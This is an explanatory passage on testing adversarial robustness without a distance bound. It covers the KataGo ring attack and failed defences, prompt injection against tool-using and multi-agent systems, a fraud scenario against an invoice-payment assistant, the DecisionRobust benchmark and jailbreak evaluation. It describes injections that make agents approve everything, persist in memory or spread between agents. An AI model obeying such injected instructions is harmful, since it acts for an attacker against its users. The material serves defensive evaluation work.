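The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A player stronger than KataGo would beat amateurs too, so these results are evidence that the attacker exploits a particular weakness in KataGo.

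People can use the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By contrast, 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo by two games to one in ordinary play in July 2026.

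The weakness may still exist. In August 2026 the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that the best Go programs now lose to people who play chaotically and pretend to be hopeless, even with nine stones at stake, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description resembles the ring attack, but a livestream remark is weaker evidence than a test.

### Why distance does not describe the Go attack

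The attacker in these games never alters an input. KataGo receives the true board at every move, and there is no clean board from which to measure a perturbation. The six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, last between 345 and 385 moves. The position at the end results from both players' moves, including those KataGo played to build the ring.

The number of changed stones is not a useful measure of perturbation size in Go, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Two boards that differ at one point may therefore call for different moves and have different winners, and a program that judged all such pairs alike would play very badly. The attack also has no natural budget, because every legal move adds one stone, whether the move is good or bad.

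Wang and colleagues describe a perturbation attack on Go by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo with fewer than 50 visits play badly by adding two chosen moves to a board. The added moves barely changed the winning chances estimated by a deeper search, so the attack is close to a small perturbation that preserves the right answer. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record implies KataGo itself had chosen a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

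Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that Go has no obvious counterpart to robustness in a perturbation ball. They use three definitions instead. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

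### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and by these standards none was robust. In the first, which KataGo's developers introduced in December 2022, a small share of training games started from ring positions. The second took nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against that defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

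| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| training on ring positions, to December 2023 | sacrifice trick, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| training on ring positions, to December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| training on ring positions, to May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
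| nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The program trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker, and the separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round defender at 512 visits almost always lost at 4,096. But each new attacker found a variation of the ring, or in one case a new trick. People find the variations similar and equally easy to answer, so the programs had apparently learned particular rings rather than the general idea.

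The order in which the attacker and defender train explains much of this. Defending against a fixed attacker took little computation, but a new attacker trained after the defender stopped learning often needed only a small fraction of the defender's computation, less than 5% in one case. Tseng and colleagues suggest either training against a far larger variety of attacks or letting the defender keep learning while the attacker probes it. Their nine-round defence used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them, so faster search for attacks would help the defender most.

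*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer network design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker won 24% of 720 games against it, played from 24 positions with a ring already on the board, compared with 70% against a comparable convolutional network. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed design, and KataGo's defence, which had reduced a fixed attacker's success to zero, did not last.

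### Assistants that use tools

A language-model agent that reads web pages, files and messages also runs in a loop, and prompt injection is then an attack on a trajectory. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, set out a threat model in this form. At step $t$ the agent has a context

$$H_t=(u,\,a_1,\,o_1,\,\dots,\,a_{t-1},\,o_{t-1})$$

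where $u$ contains the developer's instructions and the user's task, the $a$'s are the agent's actions so far and the $o$'s are the results. An action consists of text and possibly calls to tools, such as opening a page or sending an email. The run ends when the agent makes no further calls.

The attacker can replace some of the results $o_t$ with any content, but can't directly change the agent's actions, the model's parameters, the software that runs the tools or $u$. The attacker knows how the defence works, apart from secret credentials. Unlike the state-adversarial model, this threat model has no set $B(s)$. It instead limits which results the attacker can write, and the agent's own actions determine whether it ever reads them.

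Two conditions on the finished trajectory, the same two that AgentDojo checks, replace the correct label:

$$\Phi_{\text{attack}}(\tau)=1\ \text{ if the attacker's task was done},\qquad \Phi_{\text{user}}(\tau)=1\ \text{ if the user's task was done}$$

A good defence keeps the first at 0 and the second at 1, and does not make the agent worse when nobody attacks. He and colleagues also distinguish a static attacker, who writes the injection before the run and never queries the target, from an adaptive one, who watches what the agent does and revises the injection. The adaptive attacker therefore has a policy for revising the message across many runs, as well as the message used in each run.

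In He and colleagues' tests on a small open model, the most successful static attack on each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Still, some defences that rarely failed against static attacks failed in up to half of the adaptive tests.

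Their own defence trains the agent to check, after each tool result, whether its next action follows from the user's task. During training, the agent is rewarded only for completed runs in which it finishes the user's task and rejects the attacker's. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against another. If each attack ran on all 40 cases, that is seven and nine successes out of 240. This is a large improvement, but the Go results are a reason for caution about how well the defence would work against a new attacker trained specifically to defeat the agent's reasoning.

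A conversation can also build up over several turns, so that each message seems harmless and only the whole exchange reaches the attacker's goal.

### Memory and messages between agents

An injected instruction stays in $H_t$ once it gets there, so an agent that read a poisoned page at step 3 still has the text in its context at step 10, when it may have access to something more valuable. If the agent saves notes for later use, the instruction can outlast the run. The user may start a new task a week later that involves no hostile page, and the agent reads the instruction from its own memory. A test that examined each run separately would find an attack that had no effect in the first and no outside attacker in the second, so the trajectory has to include both runs.

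Memory can increase the number of runs that repeated attacks affect. Suppose each of 50 runs has a 2% chance of an infection. Without memory, the attacker affects one run on average. If the first infection enters a memory that nobody cleans and takes effect in every run from then on, the average rises to about 19 runs. The chance of at least one infection is 64% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show the difference. Deleting the hostile page afterwards doesn't help, because the copy in memory remains.

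An injected instruction can also spread from one agent to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns tasks to the other five, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse, check compliance and write the output. Suppose a document instructs the compliance agent to approve everything, and the agent obeys. The orchestrator trusts that agent, so it passes the approval on without checking, although it never saw the document. A filter on incoming documents can't catch the instruction at that point, because it is now in an internal message.

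Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. Injection succeeded in 43% of attempts through tool results, 31% through messages between agents, 28% through the orchestrator's coordination and 19% through direct user input. These are the highest rates among three models from 2024, so they probably overstate the risk with current models. But the texts were fixed before the defences, so an adaptive attacker could do better.

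Like the vehicle's deviation, the spread of an infection depends on a multiplier, in this case the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. If an infected agent messages five others and each message has a 31% chance of infecting its reader, the multiplier is 1.55, and the infection tends to grow until it has reached most of the system. If the multiplier is below one, the infection tends to die out. Paul and Nandy attached a signature and a record of origin to each message, which reduced the success rate of attacks through messages to 2.8%. That would lower the multiplier in this example to 0.14.

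A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an infected agent can sign its messages too. Protection in that case must come from the record of origin, if the receiving agent uses it to treat anything derived from an outside document as untrusted. Paul and Nandy also checked the content of messages, watched for unusual communication and gave each agent only the tools its role requires. They report that all four measures together lowered the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for the separate categories average only 3.2%. Restricting tools depends least on recognising an attack, because an infected retrieval agent with no tool for running code can't run it, whatever instructions the document contained.

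## Stating and testing robustness without a perturbation bound

Sticky notes, mismatched captions and moves in a game of Go have no norm in common. One formula can still describe attacks that use any of them, if it leaves open what the attacker may do and which outcomes are acceptable. Let $z$ be a task: the user's request, the facts that determine the right outcome, and the documents and permissions that the attacker cannot touch. The attacker follows a policy $\alpha$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{A}(z)$, the system responds, and together they produce a run $\tau$. If $G(z,\alpha)$ is the set of acceptable runs, the risk is

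$$\text{risk}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}(z)}\Pr\big[\tau\notin G(z,\alpha)\big]\Big]$$

The probability is over any randomness in the run, such as a language model's sampling of words. The maximum is over the attacker's policies for each task, and the expectation is over tasks. Robustness is 1 minus the risk. The acceptable set depends on the attacker's policy because the attacker's inputs can change what the system should do. For example, if an attacking supplier sends a smaller invoice than usual, the correct payment is also smaller.

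The bounded image problem is a special case:

| Part of the general form | Bounded attack on an image classifier |
|---|---|
| task $z$ | an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ |
| allowed policies $\mathcal{A}(z)$ | choose one perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that leaves every pixel valid |
| run $\tau$ | the label $f(x+\delta)$ |
| acceptable runs $G$ | the label $y$ and nothing else |

With these choices the probability is 1 when $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to robust error.

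Giving the attacker more actions never lowers the risk if the set of acceptable outcomes stays the same, and accepting more outcomes never raises it. A robustness claim therefore means little unless it specifies both the attacker's possible actions and the acceptable outcomes. In Go, for example, an attacker who may choose any legal moves could play perfectly. KataGo would presumably lose to perfect play without having any special weakness, so Tseng and colleagues have good reason to ask about blunders that a human would avoid.

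The formula puts the maximum inside the expectation, so the attacker picks a new policy for each task. A fraudster who sends the same email to thousands of companies picks one policy for all of them, so the maximum moves outside the expectation. Suppose one text works on two of three tasks and another works only on the third. An attacker who tailors the text to each task succeeds on all three, but one who has to send the same text everywhere succeeds on at most two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attack terminology, describes the image version, in which a single small perturbation makes a model misclassify most of the photographs it is added to.

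### An assistant that prepares payments

For example, an assistant might read suppliers' emails and attached invoice images, then queue payments for a clerk to approve. It can look up purchase orders and a register of suppliers' bank accounts. The attacker can send email but can't change the company's records or the assistant's instructions. Pixel noise, an added instruction, an invoice that contradicts its email and a sequence of messages each need a separate specification.

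| Threat | Allowed actions | Failure | Validity check | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | change each value in the invoice image by at most 8/255 | the payment differs from the printed invoice in amount, account or due date | two people who have not seen the original read the same details from the altered image | robust accuracy, reported with clean accuracy |
| Added instruction | write any text in the email or in blank areas of the invoice | the assistant takes an unauthorised action or does not prepare the correct payment | a clerk who ignored the added text would prepare the same payment as before | share of tasks with the correct payment and no unauthorised action, for a stated number of attempts |
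| Contradictory invoice and email | choose both documents, each of which may be genuine | the assistant queues a payment without reporting the conflict | a clerk confirms that the documents disagree about something that affects the payment and that company records do not settle it | share of conflicting pairs held, reported with the share of consistent pairs wrongly held |
| Sequence of messages | send up to 20 emails in 30 days, each written after reading the earlier replies | the queue contains a payment that no valid invoice supports | the log contains only allowed actions, and an auditor who has the whole record finds the payment unjustified | share of campaigns that succeed, and the amount of money queued |

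Pixel noise makes sense here only for an attacker who needs the printed invoice to look right, such as a dishonest supplier who wants an overpayment it can blame on the software. The usual budget needs more care than with photographs. If a scanner recorded a faint decimal point as 0.97 on a page with a value of 1, a change of 8/255, or 0.031, can erase it. €124.00 then becomes €12400, and an assistant that reads the larger amount has read the altered page correctly. The standard gradient search and certificates carry over, apart from the need to check that the budget doesn't allow changes to the amount shown.

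The hard part of handling an added instruction is again deciding whether it comes from someone with authority, since a request to use a new bank account may come from the real supplier or from an impostor. The task $z$ therefore has to record whether the change is genuine, and the assistant needs a way to check this without relying on the email, such as calling the number in the supplier register.

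If the amount is €1,420 on the invoice and €1,240 in the email, neither is automatically right, so the acceptable outcome is to hold the payment and report the conflict. A purchase order for €1,240 might resolve the conflict, but some companies would still want a clerk to look at it. The evaluator has to write the rule for such cases into $G$ before the test, because otherwise almost any result could count as a success.

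A sequence of messages can succeed even if each message would pass the other three tests. For example, an attacker asks the assistant to record a new contact address for a supplier. A week later, a message from that address confirms a new bank account, and then an ordinary invoice arrives. The threat model limits the attacker's number of opportunities, not the content of the messages. Prewritten sequences don't test this attacker, who reads the replies and adapts. Even if 50 such sequences were a random sample of real campaigns, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

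Separate failure counts for the four threats do not determine how often the assistant would fail against an attacker who can choose among them. Suppose noise defeats it on 10 of 100 tasks, an added instruction on 15, a contradiction on 20 and a sequence on 30. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the attacker can defeat it on 30 tasks, and if they do not overlap at all, on 75. To find the actual number, the evaluator has to record which tasks failed under each threat. An attacker who combines the methods within one run may defeat the assistant on even more tasks.

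### DecisionRobust and its validity rules

DecisionRobust, a benchmark that Lan and colleagues released in October 2026, tests the same models against both perturbations and injected instructions. These are decision models, which read an instruction and an observation and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of text. The tasks include filtering spam, choosing which tool an assistant should call, judging whether a robot arm has a secure grip and answering questions about financial tables. An invoice assistant could use such a model to choose between "pay", "hold" and "reject".

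An attack counts only if the model answered the clean version correctly. A perturbation may target any error, but it must not change the correct answer or, in text, the meaning that matters to the task. An injection targets one wrong answer chosen in advance. It may change the text's meaning, but it should add no evidence about the task, and words written over an image must leave the evidence for the right answer visible.

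Lan and colleagues enforce these rules in stages. First, two language models answer each altered task without seeing the reference answer, and the alteration passes only if both give that answer. For text, the models are GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Edits chosen for the final set then go to GPT-5, which rejects any change to a fact, quantity, condition or intention, even if the correct answer stays the same. A person makes the final decision on every text edit in that set, and people also check that blurred or compressed images are still readable. Changes to sensor readings get only the first check, because they are allowed to alter numbers. Injected instructions skip the first check unless they are inside an image.

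The label check has a large effect. Lan and colleagues built 10,093 altered texts using feedback from one model, Jev, and gave the same texts to five others. They also tested 9,716 injections based on four fixed templates, such as a command to ignore the task and select a particular answer. The table gives the share of correctly answered samples on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Text edits, all errors | Text edits, label check passed | Injection, any error | Injection, attacker's answer |
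|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 28.7% | 23.2% |

The check removes nearly half of the apparent successes on Jev and about three quarters of those on AutoTrust and OpenJEV. It also moves Bosun from apparently the most robust of the six to the second most vulnerable. Success rates drop especially steeply on a search task that depends on negation, where Jev's figure falls from 98.0% to 20.4% in the multiple-choice format, as one would expect if many of the edits reversed the right answer.

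Some real errors remain after the check. In one film review, an edit changed "god awful" to "god aiful". The review is still plainly negative, but Jev, KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1 all switched to "positive".

The checked figures may be too low. An edit fails the check if either checking model gets the answer wrong, so an edit that confuses language models in general could fail even though a person would still give the original answer. The figure for Jev also includes some randomness. Lan and colleagues sent unchanged requests to Jev eight times each. On the security-incident tasks, at least one rerun was wrong for 10% of the samples, the same share that the checked attacks defeated. There were only 30 security-incident samples, however, and on film reviews no rerun was wrong, while checked attacks succeeded on 70.4%.

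### Weak transfer

Charmer, which searches for damaging character edits, was the strongest method on Jev. Among samples whose edits passed the label check, it succeeded on 93.1% for Jev and 12.9% to 28.2% for the other five models. On the four datasets where Lan and colleagues compared search effort, it averaged 5,756 queries to Jev per sample. Charmer queried only Jev during its search, so the other models' lower rates are evidence that its edits transferred poorly, but not necessarily that those models are robust.

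Transfer was weaker still for many of the image attacks. Lan and colleagues optimised perturbations of up to 8/255 against three open models at once, for 160 image-question pairs. After label checks, the attacks succeeded on 56.3% to 64.5% of samples for those three models. Across ten models not used in the optimisation, the success rate ranged from 2.9% for OneJev-27B to 32.4% for OneJev-4B, and was below 10% for seven of them.

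Ordinary image damage sometimes caused more errors than an optimised attack. For StandardOne-8B, noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and reduced resolution caused checked errors on 47.0% of samples, against 6.2% for the transferred optimised attack. Ordinary damage had more chances to cause an error, however, because it was tested with 25 variants of each image and the optimised attack with one.

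### Resisting perturbations but not injection

For the final test, Lan and colleagues selected attacks that had fooled several models, then ran them on 30 text models and 17 vision models. Most of these had played no part in the selection. Two results stand out:

| Model | Perturbations, any error | Injection, attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, text | 11.4% (8 of 70) | 55.3% (94 of 170) |
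| Perplexity Decider v1.1-27B, images | 3.2% (6 of 190) | 45.7% (48 of 105) |

The counts, which follow from the published percentages and accuracies, leave out attacks on questions the model got wrong even without an attack. GLiNER2.5, the smaller model, answered only 49.6% of the clean perturbation samples correctly, so its 11.4% describes only that half of the questions. A model that always returned the same answer would do even better, with a success rate of zero for perturbations. The Perplexity model is better evidence because it got 95.0% of the clean perturbation samples right. But its 45.7% comes from instructions the attacker added to the question, which an outsider who can only send an invoice could not do. When the attacker wrote on the image instead, the model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 70.9%.

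The two columns also define success differently. A perturbation succeeds if it causes any error, while an injection has to produce the attacker's chosen answer, which is harder. This difference alone makes injection look less effective than it would under a common rule. The selection of attacks could bias the comparison in either direction, because each set contains examples that had already fooled other models, and the two sets may not be equally strong. The sets also use different questions in different proportions.

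The results show that a model can withstand one collection of perturbations and still follow many injected instructions, so testing the first threat is no substitute for testing the second. They do not show that injection is generally more dangerous, or that the gap for GLiNER2.5 is really 44 points. Showing either would require the same clean questions, the same definition of success, comparable search effort on each target, and attacks not selected for their success on other models.

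The larger pool in the earlier table comes closer to these conditions because it predates the selection and counts any error for both threats. OpenJEV failed on 12.8% of samples with checked text edits and 86.3% with injections, while KEV failed at almost equal rates, 20.0% and 22.5%. These results support treating robustness to each threat as a separate property more strongly than either headline pair does. The comparison is still imperfect because the text edits came from a search against Jev, while the injections came from templates without a search.

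DecisionRobust tests one decision at a time and does not track that decision's consequences through a workflow. It offers a template for testing the invoice assistant against noise and added instructions, but not against sequences of messages, and it has no separate test for contradictory documents.

### What generality costs

A wider threat model is more realistic but harder to test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe this difficulty for language models in *Position* (2025), whose 2026 conference version is subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Much of their argument is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block.

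The definition of success becomes vaguer. A program can check whether a classifier returned the label "cat", but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early evaluations searched the reply for certain phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. According to Rando and colleagues, such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them too. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies as the judge. People without expertise also can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

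Results from different papers are harder to compare when attacks have no natural limit. A limit on changes to an image keeps the right answer the same, but a jailbreak has no such constraint, because the output is forbidden whatever the prompt was. Some researchers use role play, others use gibberish strings or very long prompts, and others retrain the model. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so two papers may test different systems under the same name.

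Searching for attacks is also less effective, because gradients help less with text and the evaluator often has no exact quantity to maximise. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people writing attacks by hand outperformed automated methods. If the best attack found depends on who tried, a low success rate may reflect the testers' lack of effort rather than robustness.

Few proofs are available, because a certificate requires a precise set of attacks and a precise failure condition. CaMeL guarantees limits on the actions that untrusted content can trigger, and erase-and-check gives a guarantee for short insertions. Both guarantees are possible because the designers defined the protected property narrowly. Given these examples, Rando and colleagues make too strong a claim about systems built on language models when they argue that existing defences rely on ad hoc methods, such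 as training on known attacks or adding detectors, and that none allows a formal analysis of its security.

The difficulties also do not have to occur together. A large set of attacker actions makes the search harder, and a vague condition on the outcome makes the scoring harder. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear aim, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that an evaluator can then measure success directly. Attacks on the invoice assistant are easy to score because a program can compare the payment queue with the register, but the enormous number of possible emails still makes the search difficult. DecisionRobust is easier to score than a chatbot because its models choose from fixed answers, but it still needed two language models and human reviewers to decide which altered questions were valid.

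One reply to this pessimism is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they doubt that worst-case security has improved much and argue that weak evaluations make it hard to tell.

### The bounded problem as a test bed

Rando and colleagues distinguish work that exposes real vulnerabilities from work that tries to understand adversarial attacks, and ask researchers to state which they are doing. Demonstrating a dangerous attack can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, such as norm-bounded perturbations.

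Results on CIFAR-10 show why a fixed perturbation bound is useful. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points between 2018 and 2024, and the scores can be compared because the images, budget and standard attacks were the same. The fixed rules also let critics refute mistaken claims, such as the robustness claim for thermometer encoding. There is no comparably clear test for a claim that a chatbot is "safe".

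Carlini and colleagues give another reason to study robustness: it tracks a kind of progress that accuracy misses. A model can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing on perturbed ones. They note that the comparison with people has a limit, because people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look.

Rando and colleagues also argue that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, there is little hope for the broader ones. This is plausible for the robustness of a model by itself, but less convincing for a whole system, which can have protections that no classifier has. Progress on the broader problem can come from limiting what a mistaken model can do. For example, a company that calls suppliers before changing any bank account would stop the attack on its payment records described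 above, even if the assistant's image model failed every L-infinity test.

A test bed can use text instead of pixels. Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length, or to bounded changes to a sentence, and observe that the field has largely avoided such restrictions. A similar test for the invoice assistant would let the attacker add up to 20 tokens to the end of an email while the assistant chooses between "pay", "hold" and "reject". The set of attacks would be finite and each task would have a known answer. Researchers could compare search methods and attempt proofs, as they do with images, on a problem much closer to the real threat. They would still need to check that the added text changed no facts relevant to the payment.

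### Official definitions

NIST and the European Union both define adversarial examples without a norm or a budget, but their definitions differ. The glossary in the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. "Modified" implies that there was an original sample, but not that the change is small. The report's chapter on evasion describes adversarial examples more narrowly, as samples whose classification the attacker can change to any class they choose, often with a minimal perturbation. Read literally, this would exclude attacks that can cause only some errors, but the chapter also covers untargeted attacks.

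The EU's AI Act uses broader wording. Article 15(5), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is close to the definition of Gilmer and colleagues, because neither refers to an original input or limits the size of a change to it. The table applies the two wordings literally to the invoice assistant.

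| Threat | NIST's "adversarial example" | Article 15, paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | included | included |
| Added instruction | arguably included, but NIST has a separate term, "indirect prompt injection" | included if following the instruction counts as the model's mistake |
| Contradictory but genuine documents | doubtful, because neither document is modified | included if the attacker chose the pair to cause a mistake |
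| Sequence of messages | doubtful, because no single sample causes the failure | the general duty to resist outside manipulation is a better fit |

NIST defines prompt injection in terms of trust, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. This matches the division between the user's request and untrusted content better than any distance does. For contradictions and sequences, NIST's broader category of "integrity violation" is more useful because it covers any attack that makes a system work against its intended objectives and toward the attacker's.

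In machine-learning research, "robustness" includes resistance to both attackers and accidental changes in the data. Article 15 separates the two. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. If a supplier's typing error makes its invoice contradict its email, the case is closer to paragraph 4. If a fraudster creates the same contradiction, it falls under paragraph 5, although the assistant should respond the same way in both cases. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those that researchers use.

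The duties in Article 15 apply only to high-risk systems, which include listed sensitive uses and AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that prepares a company's own payments would probably not be high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, paragraph 5 requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", and the article sets no minimum robust accuracy. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks whose development the Commission must encourage.

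These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page explains, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
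| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet that specifies which attacks to test under Article 15 or how to score them.
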